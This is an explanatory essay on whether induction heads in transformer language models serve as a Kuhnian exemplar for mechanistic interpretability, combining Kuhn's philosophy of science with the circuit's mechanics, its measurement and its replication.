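# Induction Heads as a Candidate Kuhnian Exemplar for Mechanistic Interpretability

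## What a Kuhnian exemplar is, and the background on language models

An induction head is a component of a language model that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word in a text and raises the probability of whatever word followed it. If a text has mentioned "Antoine Lavoisier", an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Lavoisier" the next time "Antoine" appears. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic described the component in 2021. Their work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to work out from a trained neural network's numerical weights what procedure the network carries out.

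The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996) held that a field becomes a mature science when its members agree on a concrete solved problem and model their further work on it. He called this a paradigm, and later an exemplar. One of his cases is Antoine Lavoisier's use of the balance in chemistry, which helped make the weights of substances before and after a reaction a central concern of the field. Whether one small circuit can play a similar role in mechanistic interpretability depends on what Kuhn required of an exemplar. His requirements are looser than people often suppose in some respects and stricter in others.

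### Two senses of "paradigm"

*The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (Kuhn, 1962) introduced paradigms as recognised achievements that "for a time provide model problems and solutions to a community of practitioners". Such an achievement had to be novel enough to draw a lasting group of adherents away from competing approaches, and open-ended enough to leave them many problems to solve.

The book also used the word in many other senses. The philosopher Margaret Masterman counted twenty-one uses, according to Kindi's *Kuhn's Paradigms*. Kuhn replied in a Postscript dated 1969, where he gave the figure as twenty-two, attributed most of the variety to inconsistent style, and kept two senses. In the wide sense, a paradigm is everything that the members of a scientific community share, which he proposed calling a "disciplinary matrix". It includes formulas that the group uses without dispute,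 such as *f = ma*; models, such as the picture of a gas as a swarm of tiny billiard balls; and values, such as a preference for accurate predictions. It also includes paradigms in the narrow sense, the concrete problem-solutions that he renamed "exemplars".

The induction head is a candidate paradigm only in the narrow sense, as an exemplar, because one circuit can't be the whole outlook of a field. Kuhn thought scientists could share an exemplar without sharing a theory of it. They could agree that Newton or Lavoisier had solved a group of problems and still disagree about what made the solution good. For example, early nineteenth-century chemists used the combining weights from John Dalton's atomic theory while arguing over whether atoms existed.

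Still, the two senses of "paradigm" are related. Kindi argues that Kuhn was wrong to regret using the word for both, because people who keep following an exemplar build up a practice, which in time becomes a tradition. On that reading, we can recognize an exemplar by the body of later work that grew out of it.

### Rival schools, normal science and anomaly

Kuhn's most detailed example of a field before it matures is the study of electricity in the first half of the eighteenth century, when there were almost as many views of electricity as important experimenters. One group took attraction and the production of charge by rubbing as fundamental, and explained repulsion as a mechanical rebound. Another treated attraction and repulsion as equally fundamental. Both had trouble explaining conduction. A third group started from conduction and treated electricity as a fluid running through bodies,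 but had trouble explaining attraction and repulsion. Most of the experimenters read each other's work, and all of them did real experiments, but they had no common starting point.

Members of the fluid school tried to bottle the fluid, which led to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar did more than any other argument to win electricians over to his theory. Some time between 1740 and 1780, they stopped arguing about foundations and moved to narrower, more exact problems.

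Kuhn at first called the earlier stage the "pre-paradigm" period, but in the Postscript he acknowledged that the rival schools have paradigms too. A field matures when it acquires the kind of paradigm that identifies challenging puzzles, gives clues to their solution and ensures that a clever practitioner will succeed. A community can therefore have favourite examples long before it has an exemplar that supports steady work.

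Kuhn called this steady work normal science, meaning research that solves puzzles under an accepted paradigm without questioning it. A puzzle, in his sense, has an assured solution and rules about what counts as solving it. A jigsaw qualifies, but it wouldn't if its pieces were drawn at random from two different boxes, because they might not fit together. When someone fails to solve a puzzle in normal science, colleagues blame the scientist rather than the theory.

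An anomaly is a result that researchers do not expect under the accepted paradigm and cannot easily fit into it. In Kuhn's account, scientists often tolerate anomalies, whereas on the textbook view one solid counterexample refutes a theory. For sixty years after Newton's computation, the predicted motion of the moon's perigee, the point of its orbit nearest the earth, was half the observed value. A few people proposed changing the inverse-square law of gravity, but most waited, and in 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the error was in the mathematics used to apply the theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Thomas Kuhn*, anomalies stop being tolerable when they begin to undermine the practice of normal science, for instance by casting doubt on an instrument that much of the field relies on. The resulting widespread loss of confidence is a crisis, which may end with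 a new paradigm.

Standard procedures can also hide an anomaly. To test the "goodness" of a sample of air, Lavoisier and Joseph Priestley shook two volumes of it over water with one volume of nitric oxide and measured the gas left over. Ordinary air left about one volume. So did the gas we now call oxygen, and both men identified it accordingly. Much later, and partly by accident, Priestley tried four times as much nitric oxide, and almost no gas remained. Kuhn observes that by relying on the usual proportions, the two chemists had committed themselves to assuming that no gas behaves as oxygen does.

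### What an exemplar does

According to the encyclopedia entry *Thomas Kuhn*, an exemplar suggests new puzzles, suggests approaches to solving them, and is the standard by which scientists judge proposed solutions.

Newton's *Principia* shows how an exemplar generates puzzles. It implied that two unit masses at unit distance attract each other with the same force everywhere in the universe, but Newton could solve his own problems without knowing the size of that force. That value certainly existed, but no one had measured it. Henry Cavendish made the famous measurement in the 1790s, and physicists have refined the value ever since.

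The best example of one solution leading to the next is a sequence in mechanics that Kuhn describes in the Postscript. Galileo found that a ball rolling down a slope gains just enough speed to climb back to its original height on a second slope, however steep, and he learned to see this as like the swing of a pendulum with all its mass at one point. Christiaan Huygens then studied a real pendulum, whose mass is spread out. He imagined it as a collection of Galileo's point pendulums whose bonds could be released in mid-swing; their common centre of gravity could then rise only to the height from which it had fallen. Daniel Bernoulli found the speed of a jet of water from a hole in a tank by treating each particle, once out, as if it flew upward separately like one of Huygens's released points. The principle "Actual descent equals potential ascent" covers all three cases, but Kuhn called the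 bare statement virtually impotent. Huygens and Bernoulli each took from his predecessor a way of seeing a new problem as like an old one.

An exemplar's role as a standard is the easiest to overlook. Many of Newton's contemporaries faulted his account of gravity because it named no mechanism by which one body pulls on another across empty space. The objection lost its force once physicists accepted the account and began to judge later theories by it. Coulomb's law of electrical attraction names no mechanism either, but physicists did not hold that against it, and its resemblance to Newton's equation even counted in its favour.

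Kuhn believed that scientists acquire all this by working through examples and not by learning rules. Physics students, he noted, often report that they have understood a chapter perfectly and cannot do the problems at the end. The reason is that *f = ma* is less a law than a sketch of one. For a falling body it becomes

*mg = m d²s/dt²*

and for a simple pendulum of length *l*

*mg sin θ = −ml d²θ/dt²*

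while a pair of connected oscillators needs two equations, and a gyroscope something harder still to recognise as a relative of the original. No rule tells the student which version to write down. After enough problems the student sees which familiar case the new one resembles.

Kuhn also distinguished using an exemplar from rote copying. A Latin pupil who has learned *amo, amas, amat* can produce *laudo, laudas, laudat* mechanically, and any regular verb of the same class would have worked as the model. A scientific exemplar is more like a judicial decision in common law, which later judges extend to cases that its author never considered. So finding the same thing again in a new place is weak evidence that a result is an exemplar. It is stronger evidence if people have applied the solution to a different kind of problem.

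Kindi disputes the sharp contrast between exemplars and rules. In her view, exemplars set rules, and a tradition consists of people following those rules. The disagreement matters for induction heads because researchers have both a case worked out in detail in small models and a numerical test. Anyone can run the test on a component of another model, even without having absorbed the example.

A community must also accept the exemplar. Kuhn insisted that a paradigm governs a group of practitioners, not a subject matter, so anyone looking for a paradigm must first find the group. He expected these communities to have perhaps a hundred members, sometimes far fewer, and he thought a revolution might involve fewer than twenty-five people. The youth and modest size of mechanistic interpretability are therefore no obstacle. Kuhn located a community's exemplars in its textbooks, lectures and laboratory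 exercises, and in the published solutions that show working scientists how to do their job.

Evidence can show whether the induction head meets these conditions. Did the result raise problems that researchers then tried to solve? Did they solve other problems in the same way? Do they judge other explanations of network behaviour by comparing them with it? Do newcomers learn to do this research by working through it? Does any of this hold beyond the group that produced the result?

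### Why an exemplar may contain errors

An exemplar does not have to be strictly accurate. Kuhn lists Aristotle's analysis of motion and Ptolemy's computations of planetary position beside the work of Lavoisier and James Clerk Maxwell, though later scientists abandoned both Aristotle's physics and Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy. Ptolemy's predictions never quite matched the best observations, even in his own time, and his successors spent much of their effort on the discrepancies. Franklin's theory never fully explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Kuhn wrote that the success of a paradigm is at the start largely a promise, visible in a few selected and incomplete examples.

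Lavoisier himself, for example, held to the end of his life that oxygen was a "principle of acidity", and that oxygen gas formed only when this principle combined with caloric, a supposed substance of heat. Both ideas were wrong. Chemists dropped the principle of acidity only after 1810, and caloric lasted until the 1860s. By then oxygen had long been a standard chemical substance.

Being correct is not enough to make a piece of work an exemplar either. Aristarchus proposed that the earth goes round the sun in the third century BC, some eighteen centuries before Copernicus, but the earth-centred system then had no difficulties that his proposal would have relieved, and no tradition of research grew from it. The accuracy of the usual description of an induction head therefore does not by itself settle whether it is an exemplar. An error in the description would seriously weaken the case if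 it undermined the work that others had modelled on the description, or if it lay in the tools they had borrowed from it.

This leniency makes Kuhn's scheme easy to abuse, since an admirer can dismiss almost any failed prediction as a puzzle for later. The functions of an exemplar provide a safeguard, because we can check whether people have used a result to find and solve other problems.

### Interpretability before the induction head

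In March 2020, before anyone had described an induction head, a group at OpenAI applied Kuhn's scheme to their own field. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found his account of pre-paradigmatic fields "eerily reminiscent of interpretability today", and credited Tom McGrath of DeepMind with pointing out the connection. Researchers did not agree on what they were studying, which methods to use, or how to evaluate a result.

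The last of these disagreements was the most troublesome. People with a background in deep learning wanted a benchmark that would score interpretability methods. People who had come from the study of human–computer interaction wanted to test whether explanations helped users. These are different ideas of what a good result is, much as the electricians had different ideas of what an electrical theory ought to explain. (The essay files both immature fields and fields in crisis under "extraordinary science". Kuhn kept the two apart, though he thought research in them looks similar.)

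Olah and colleagues proposed natural science as the model instead. A researcher would study a neural network as a biologist studies an organism, making empirical claims that experiments could refute. Claims about a whole network are hard to state and harder to test, so they recommended starting with circuits, small sets of connected parts within the network. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights. Each claim about a circuit covers very little of what the network does, but they hoped that claims about the whole could eventually rest on many such claims.

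In InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, they had found units that respond to curves at particular angles, and they gave seven arguments that these units really detect curves. Some arguments used methods from neuroscience, such as showing the units artificial curves, or rotating images until one unit stopped responding and the unit for the next angle started. For others, they worked out a curve-detecting procedure from the circuit's weights, then set weights by hand to carry it out. The handmade version behaved much like the original. They called these arguments a general toolkit for testing other cases, so they were offering curve detectors as something like an exemplar.

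How far such work could spread depended on whether similar circuits form in different networks, and the group admitted having only anecdotal evidence that they do. They compared their claims to three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of these, that the cell is the unit of living things and that it is both an independent entity and a building block. The third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong, but cell biology survived the error.

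Chris Olah, the essay's lead author, later worked at Anthropic, where he was one of the researchers who studied induction heads. Some of the people who said the field lacked a paradigm therefore also supplied a candidate for one, so the evidence to look for is adoption by other groups.

### How a language model works

Moving from curve detectors to induction heads also meant moving from images to text. A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Nearly all the models relevant here are transformers, which pass information through a stack of layers.

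A transformer first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer then updates the vector at every position in the text by adding to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into probabilities for the next token.

A typical layer has two parts. One is a set of attention heads. At each position, an attention head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones; the weights are never negative and sum to one. The head then takes a weighted average of information from those positions and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. The other part is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, a small network that processes the vector at each position separately. Leaving out some rescaling steps, a layer with *k* heads changes the vector *x* at a position as follows:

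*x′ = x + h₁ + h₂ + … + hₖ*

*x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)*

where *h₁* to *hₖ* are the outputs of the heads. Heads can draw on earlier positions, and an MLP cannot. Any procedure that depends on what happened earlier in the text, as induction does, must therefore pass through attention heads at some point.

Programmers usually write the attention step differently, joining the outputs of all the heads end to end and multiplying the result by one large matrix. The notes *Transformer Circuits*, which review the 2021 Anthropic paper on the subject, explain that the two versions are mathematically equivalent. The sum is more useful for reverse engineering because it separates the heads' contributions, so a researcher can study or remove each one.

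Ablation means removing a component's contribution to the model. The experimenter sets the component's output to zero, or replaces it with its average output or its output on some other text, and measures how much worse the model performs. These methods can give different results. A later layer may depend on a head's typical output, so setting that output to zero can hurt performance for reasons unrelated to the head's particular function.

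During training, an algorithm gradually adjusts the model's weights to improve its predictions. Developers often save intermediate copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and anyone who has them can find out when a component first appeared.

### Loss and the two measures of in-context learning

The usual measure of prediction error is the loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

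*loss = −ln p*

The loss is measured in nats. A model that gives the right token a probability of 1 has a loss of 0. If it gives the right token a probability of one half, the loss is about 0.69 nats, and if it gives 50,000 tokens equal probability, the loss is about 10.8 nats. Lowering the loss by one nat means multiplying the probability of the right token by about 2.7.

In-context learning means that a model uses material in its prompt to make better predictions, without any change to its weights. Researchers measure it in two ways, and much of the later dispute about induction heads depends on which measure they mean.

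The token-loss difference is the measure that Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, used. They took stretches of text 512 tokens long and compared the average loss at the 50th token with the average loss at the 500th:

*token-loss difference = L₅₀ − L₅₀₀*

Suppose that a model's loss averages 3.0 nats at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th. The 0.4-nat difference means that the model typically gives the later token about one and a half times the probability it gives the earlier one. Researchers can compute this difference from ordinary text at every checkpoint. But it combines the effects of everything the 450 extra tokens might reveal, such as a character's name, the topic or the author's punctuation habits. It also leaves out whatever the model had already learned from the text by token 50.

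Few-shot accuracy is how often a model answers correctly after seeing a few worked examples in its prompt. For example, a prompt might list several English words with their French translations and end with an untranslated English word. The experimenter counts how often the model gives the right French word. This is closer to what most people mean by learning, since the model has to infer the task from the examples. The score depends on the task and the number of examples, and it has to be compared with the accuracy of guessing, which is 50% when there are two equally common answers.

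One of the two measures can easily change while the other does not. A prompt with five translated words may be shorter than 50 tokens, and the token-loss difference then excludes everything the model learns from it. Accuracy depends only on whether the model ranks the right answer first. If a model raises the probability of the correct word from 1 per cent to 30 per cent while a wrong word is at 40 per cent, its loss on that word falls by 3.4 nats but its accuracy does not change.

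## How an induction head works

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, found induction heads by studying transformers with at most two layers, no MLPs and typically 12 attention heads per layer. Induction heads formed only in the two-layer models, because an induction head depends on information that another head has written in an earlier layer. The circuit therefore consists of two heads, although researchers usually name it after the later one.

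### The circuit step by step

Suppose that a text contains the surname "Dursley", and that a little later the model has read the first part of the name again. The name is rare, so the model handles it as three tokens:

D | urs | ley … D | urs

The next token should be "ley". Two heads produce this prediction in three steps.

1. The previous-token head, in the first layer, attends at every position to the position just before it and writes a copy of that earlier token into the current position. At "ley", it writes "urs".
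2. The induction head, in the second layer, compares the current token, which is the second "urs", with the copies that the previous-token head has left at earlier positions. The copy at the position of "ley" matches, so the induction head attends there.
3. The induction head then copies the token at that position, "ley", to the output. This makes "ley" more probable as the next token.

After the first step, the position of "ley" holds information about two tokens. The information about each stays separate because the residual stream typically has 768 dimensions in these models, and the previous-token head can write into dimensions that the original token hardly uses.

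The two heads' weights need not contain anything about the name Dursley. At the second "D", the same procedure predicts "urs", because the position of the first "urs" holds a copy of "D". If the current token has not occurred before, the induction head attends to a special token at the start of the text. The vector it copies from there is small, so the head adds almost nothing to the prediction. Elhage and colleagues therefore often plotted each attention weight multiplied by the length of the vector that the head moved.

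### Attention scores and weights

An attention head has four matrices of weights. Two of them, *W_Q* and *W_K*, turn the residual stream vector *xᵢ* at the current position into a query and the vector *xⱼ* at an earlier position into a key. The attention score is the dot product of the query and the key:

*sᵢⱼ = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ*

A function called the softmax then turns the scores into the attention weights:

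*Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)*

The sum runs over the current position and all earlier ones. (In practice programmers also divide the scores by a constant.)

Suppose that the score is 5 at the matching position and 0 at 20 others. Since *e⁵* is about 148.4 and *e⁰* is 1, the match gets a weight of

*148.4 / (148.4 + 20) ≈ 0.88*

and each of the other positions gets about 0.006. In a longer text the same score is worth less. With 2,000 other positions, close to the limit of 2,048 tokens in these models, the weight falls to about 0.07, and the head would need a score of about 9.6 to restore it to 0.88. If "urs" has occurred twice before with different continuations, and both matches score 5 against 20 other positions, each gets a weight of about 0.47 and the head promotes both continuations.

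The other two matrices, *W_V* and *W_O*, determine what the head writes at the current position:

*hᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ*

The four matrices appear in these formulas only as two products, *W_QK = W_QᵀW_K* and *W_OV = W_O W_V*, so Elhage and colleagues could study a head as two separate parts. The QK circuit determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit determines what it writes. If a researcher records the attention weights and holds them fixed, the head's output is a linear function of its input, which is much easier to analyse than the whole head.

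These circuits become readable when expressed in terms of tokens. Let *W_E* be the matrix that turns tokens into vectors, and *W_U* the matrix that turns the final vector into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Another softmax converts the logits into probabilities. The product *W_U W_OV W_E* is a table with a row and a column for every token. Each entry gives the change in the row token's logit when the head attends fully to the column token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table for a single head has about 2.5 billion entries.

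### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer model without MLPs, the logits are the sum of a direct contribution from the current token and a contribution from each attention head. The direct contribution can only reflect which tokens tend to follow the current one, as "Obama" follows "Barack". A head's contribution also depends on the tokens it attends to. Elhage and colleagues describe a head in this model as a collection of "skip-trigrams", rules of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, make C more likely".

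Skip-trigrams are enough for some crude copying. In one of the one-layer models studied, 10 of the 12 heads mostly raised the probability of whatever token they attended to. But these heads attended to tokens that could plausibly come next according to statistics learned in training, regardless of what had followed the current token earlier in the text. They also made characteristic mistakes. A head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because its QK and OV circuits each handle only two of the three tokens.

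A small example shows what is missing. Compare two texts:

red 4 blue 7 red

blue 4 red 7 red

Both texts end in "red" and have "4" and "7" in the same positions, but induction predicts "4" after the first and "7" after the second. A first-layer head computes each attention score from only the two tokens involved and their positions, so "4" gets the same score in both texts, and so does "7". The ratio of their attention weights is therefore fixed, so the head can't attend more to "4" in the first text and more to "7" in the second. To do that, its score for "4" would have to depend on the token before "4", but in the first layer that information isn't yet available at the position of "4".

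*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves a more general limit. A one-layer transformer with *h* heads, *m* dimensions and *p* bits of precision can solve the task on texts of *n* tokens only if *hmp* grows at least in proportion to *n*. With two layers, *h* and *m* can stay constant and *p* needs to grow only with the logarithm of *n*, if the vocabulary is no larger than *n*.

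Their proof uses a game in which Alice has *k* bits and Bob knows the position of the one he wants. Alice doesn't know that position and may send only one message, so she needs to send at least *k* bits. Sanford and colleagues turned the game into an induction problem by putting Alice's bits in every second position of a text. Bob puts a question mark before the bit he wants and a zero before each of the others. The text ends in another question mark, so the correct continuation is the bit Bob wants. In a one-layer transformer, each head's output at the end is a weighted average, and Alice can calculate her part of it without seeing Bob's tokens. She can send him her part for every head using a number of bits proportional to *hmp*. If the transformer always answers correctly, this number must be at least *k*.

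The theorem matters most for very long texts. A one-layer model with 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers has an *hmp* of about 147,000, so the bound doesn't rule out induction over 2,048 tokens. The proof also covers one-layer models that can use any function to convert the final vector into an answer. Elhage and colleagues' models have only a matrix at that step, and the fixed ratio of attention weights is the more relevant obstacle for them.

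### K-composition

A second layer removes the obstacle because its heads read vectors that the first layer has already changed. Write *eⱼ* for the vector of the token at position *j*, and *P* for the OV matrix of the previous-token head. If that head attends entirely to the preceding position, the vector at position *j* after the first layer is

*xⱼ = eⱼ + P eⱼ₋₁*

plus whatever the other heads have added. Putting this into the formula for the attention score and multiplying out gives several terms. The one that matters for induction is

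*eᵢᵀ W_QK P eⱼ₋₁*

An induction head compares the current token with the token just before position *j*. In the example, the second "urs" matches the first, so the score at "ley" is high.

Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the output of an earlier head helps form the keys of a later one. In Q-composition the earlier output helps form the queries, and in V-composition it becomes part of what the later head copies. Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, while V-composition makes two heads act in sequence like a single additional head. For example, two previous-token heads can together fetch information from two tokens back. When they removed the contributions of V-composition from their two-layer model, its predictions became only slightly worse.

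They write the induction term compactly as

*Id ⊗ h_prev ⊗ W*

The three parts describe the query, the key and the comparison between them. *Id*, the identity, means that the query uses the token at the current position. *h_prev* means that the key uses information from one position earlier. *W* is another table with a row and a column for every token, and it gives the score for each pair:

*W = W_Eᵀ W_QK P W_E*

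An ideal induction head might have 5s on the diagonal of this table and 0s elsewhere. The score would then be 5 when the two tokens were identical and 0 otherwise, as in the calculation above.

The previous-token head copies a token in a changed form. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) describes the copy as a remapped vector, *P eⱼ₋₁*, and the induction head's QK matrix has to match a token's ordinary form with its remapped form. This match is not visible in either head's weights alone, so a researcher has to multiply the two heads' matrices together to see what the circuit does. A researcher who looked only at where the previous-token head attends would also miss its role, since attending to the previous token seems to have little to do with repetition.

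### The test for positive eigenvalues

Nobody can inspect billions of entries by eye, so Elhage and colleagues needed a summary. An eigenvector of a matrix *M* is a vector *v* that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue *λ* is the scaling factor:

*Mv = λv*

If *M* is an OV table and *λ* is positive, *v* represents a combination of tokens that raises its own logits. These might be different spellings of one word, or plural words in general. A table that copies tokens should therefore have mostly positive eigenvalues. *W* should too, if it gives high scores to identical tokens. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones.

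To put this on a scale, Olsson and colleagues divided the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values:

*Σλ / Σ|λ|*

The result is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive and close to 0 for a typical random matrix.

An induction head should score highly on both its OV table and its *W*. When Elhage and colleagues plotted the heads of their two-layer model by these two measures, all the induction heads fell in the extreme corner where both are high. They concluded that this test was not circular, even though they had singled out these heads for their strong K-composition. Strong composition means that the product of the matrices is large, which doesn't make its eigenvalues positive, and they had not used the OV tables to choose the heads.

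Positive eigenvalues are good evidence of copying but not proof. For example, with a vocabulary of two tokens, a table with rows (4, 3) and (−2, −1) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet the entry of −1 means that the second token lowers its own logit. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that such cases exist but kept the measure because it agreed with their manual inspection of the heads.

Another of their measurements had a more serious problem. To find out which heads worked together, they had compared the size of the product of two heads' matrices with the sizes of the matrices themselves. After publication, they found that a bug had made their software multiply the matrices in the wrong order. The published diagram showed the induction heads composing with a single first-layer head. In the corrected diagram, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction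 heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The two-head circuit is therefore the minimal form of induction, but it does not completely describe even this small model. Later tests measured how much of the heads' behaviour the circuit leaves out.

### A second algorithm in GPT-2

Olsson and colleagues also reported evidence of a different induction algorithm in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. It copies a token's position instead of its identity. Suppose that "D", "urs" and "ley" are at positions 10, 11 and 12, and that the second "urs" is at position 41. At position 41, an earlier head attends to the first "urs", at position 11, and writes a code for "11" into the current position. The induction head turns this into a code for "12" and uses it as its query. It then attends to position 12 and copies "ley". This is Q-composition because the earlier head's output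 helps form the query.

A single matrix can add one to any position. Many transformers encode position with sine and cosine waves, so that position *n* corresponds to a point on a circle:

*(cos αn, sin αn)*

Moving from position *n* to *n* + 1 rotates the point by the same angle *α* for every *n*, so a fixed matrix can perform the rotation. Researchers call this method pointer arithmetic, after the programming technique of calculating with memory addresses.

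Pointer arithmetic works only if the heads can copy positional information. GPT-2 adds a code for each position to the residual stream at the start, where any head can read it. Anthropic's models use the code only to calculate queries and keys, so their OV circuits cannot copy it. According to companion exercises on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic published this work, the same limitation applies to rotary attention, another common way to encode position.

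GPT-2 doesn't seem to depend on pointer arithmetic alone. *Talking Heads* (2024) examines K-composition between a previous-token head in GPT-2 and an induction head in the next layer. Callum McDougall's walkthrough, *Induction heads*, notes that Q-composition heads seem to form less easily, though much depends on the architecture. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) describes both algorithms for two-layer models. It also rewrites an established model of how people recall lists of words so that it closely resembles the Q-composition version.

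Both algorithms make the induction head attend to the same place and copy the same token, so its attention and output alone are not enough to tell which one it is using.

### From weights to behaviour

In the 2021 work, an induction head was mainly a mechanism that researchers could identify in the weights. Olsson and colleagues, many of whom had worked on that paper, later admitted that it had been vague about the definition and had described a group of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. In 2022 they defined induction heads by their behaviour, because they wanted to look for them in much larger models with MLPs, where analysing the weights is far harder.

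Under the 2022 definition, an induction head is any head that, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, attends to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current one (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). Random tokens rule out the possibility that the head attends to a token merely because it is a plausible continuation, as a simple copying head might do with "ley" in ordinary text. In a random sequence, no token is more plausible than another until the sequence repeats.

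For a sequence of *N* random tokens that appears twice, the prefix-matching score of a head is

*score = (1/N) Σᵢ Aᵢ,ᵢ₋ₙ₊₁*

where *n* = *N* and *i* runs over the positions in the second copy, from *N* + 1 to 2*N*. The earlier copy of the token at position *i* is *N* places back, so the token after it is *N* − 1 places back. A head that always attended there would score 1. A head that spread its attention evenly over a sequence of 25 tokens and its repeat would score about 0.03. Olsson and colleagues used 25 tokens repeated four times, with a special token at the start, and averaged the results over ten such sequences. *N* can vary: *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of the small version of GPT-2, used 100 random tokens and one repeat.

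The copying score uses 25 random tokens without a repeat. Olsson and colleagues converted the head's output into changes in the logits, subtracted the average change and set negative values to zero. They then calculated the share of the remaining increase that went to the attended token, and rescaled it so that a head scores 1 if it raises only the attended token's logit and −1 if it raises only the logits of other tokens.

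In September 2022, Olsson and colleagues changed their definition of an induction head to say that it attends to tokens that "were followed by" the current one. This is backwards, since "ley" comes after "urs", but their next sentence correctly describes the target as the token that induction would predict. *Induction* (Demidov and Goswami, 2024), a university course page, repeats the reversed wording. A reader who has worked through the "Dursley" example can spot the error, but someone who follows the definition literally would score the wrong positions. This fits Kuhn's view that scientists learn more from worked examples than from stated rules.

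The change of definition made induction heads much easier to find. Anyone who can record a model's attention patterns can compute the prefix-matching score for every head at every checkpoint, without working out how the heads interact. The definition also covers heads that use either K-composition or pointer arithmetic. In small attention-only models, where researchers can apply both approaches, Olsson and colleagues found that the two behavioural scores correlated well with the corresponding measurements of the models' weights.

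But a high score does not show how a head works. *Some common confusion about induction heads*, a post by a researcher who had worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that many people overlook this. They explain the two-head mechanism, which researchers had established in small models, and then cite results about large models in which researchers had identified the heads by behaviour alone. Papers still use the term in different ways. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines induction heads as a circuit of at least two attention heads, while *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) uses the term for a whole transformer that performs the task. The post notes that Neel Nanda, who worked on both Anthropic papers, has a clearer convention. He uses "induction circuit" for the mechanism and "induction head" for a head that behaves in the required way.

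The scores are also a limited guide to what a head does in ordinary text. The post suggests that some heads may normally do something more complicated and fall back on induction when random tokens give them nothing else to use. For example, four heads in GPT-2 small are in the top 10% on both scores, but *Interpretability in the Wild* classes only two of them as induction heads. It classes the other two as "name movers", which play a different role later in the same circuit. The scores can also miss relevant heads. In a comment below the post, its writer mentions other heads in this model that depend strongly on distant context but score low on the induction test. Some heads that pass the test match similar tokens as well as identical ones.

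The behavioural definition is therefore useful for surveying many models, but meeting it doesn't by itself show that a head uses the mechanism described in 2021.

### What made it a solved puzzle

Elhage and colleagues saw that a few heads in the two-layer model clearly worked together, and they wanted to know what the composition was for and how it worked. They already understood the one-layer models in a weaker sense, which they compared to understanding a large database. They could look up any entry and know what it meant, but there was too much to keep in mind. In the two-layer model they found an algorithm short enough to state in a sentence.

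The algorithm also led to testable predictions. If the heads really matched tokens and moved one place forward, they should work even on random tokens, which are nothing like the model's training text. Elhage and colleagues tried a random sequence repeated three times, and the induction heads attended to the predicted positions, which they called "pretty strong evidence" for the hypothesis. The proposed mechanism implied that both *W* and the OV tables should have mostly positive eigenvalues, and they did. It also implied that one-layer models lacked induction heads only because their keys contained no information about the preceding token, a claim that Olsson and colleagues later tested by changing how the models form keys.

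Olsson and colleagues cared most that the explanation came from the weights. They compared it to a programmer recognising an algorithm in source code, and argued that anyone who trusts the analysis can know how an induction head behaves without running the model. They had done this analysis only for small attention-only models. They could not yet reverse-engineer an induction head in a model with MLPs, which hold about two-thirds of the weights in a standard transformer.

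## Replication across laboratories, model families and training runs

Elhage and colleagues worked out the induction circuit in small models that Anthropic had trained. Researchers elsewhere have since reported induction heads in many other models, but these reports establish different things. Some researchers reproduced only the attention pattern, which the prefix-matching score measures. Others reproduced the circuit, which also requires evidence of copying and of how the two heads work together. Others reproduced the causal effect by showing that removing heads makes the model worse at repeating material from its context.

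The attention pattern is the easiest of these to measure. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026), for example, calculates its induction score entirely from attention weights, on a sequence of 1,000 common tokens repeated once. But a head can attend to the right token without copying it. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces heads back to the training texts that produced them. Its method was worse at finding texts that promote induction when it used only a head's attention than when it also used what the head writes.

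### The replications printed with the 2022 paper

Olsson and colleagues invited outside researchers who were already studying induction heads to comment on their paper, and printed two replications with it.

Adam Scherlis reported that Redwood Research had reliably found induction heads in two-layer attention-only transformers, often with one previous-token head in the first layer and one induction head in the second. The weights roughly matched the 2021 description, in the K-composition between the two heads and in the copying by the OV circuit. Redwood had therefore reproduced the circuit as well as the attention pattern, though in the same kind of model Anthropic used.

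Redwood also tested how well simple rules describe where each head attends. The researchers replaced a head's attention scores with idealised ones and compared the damage with the damage from removing the head:

*share recovered = (L_removed − L_idealised) / (L_removed − L_original)*

Each *L* is the model's average loss. If removing a head raises the loss by 0.20 nats and idealising its attention raises it by 0.07, the rule recovers 0.13 of the 0.20 nats, or 65%.

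For the previous-token head, attending to exactly the previous token recovered 99% of the difference. For the induction head, the rule was to attend to the first token of the text and to whatever had followed exact matches of the current token, which recovered about 65%. Adding matches of the last two tokens raised this to about 75%. The test left each head's OV circuit in place, so it checked only the description of where the head attends. Redwood later applied causal scrubbing, a stricter test, and recovered only 35% under the standard description.

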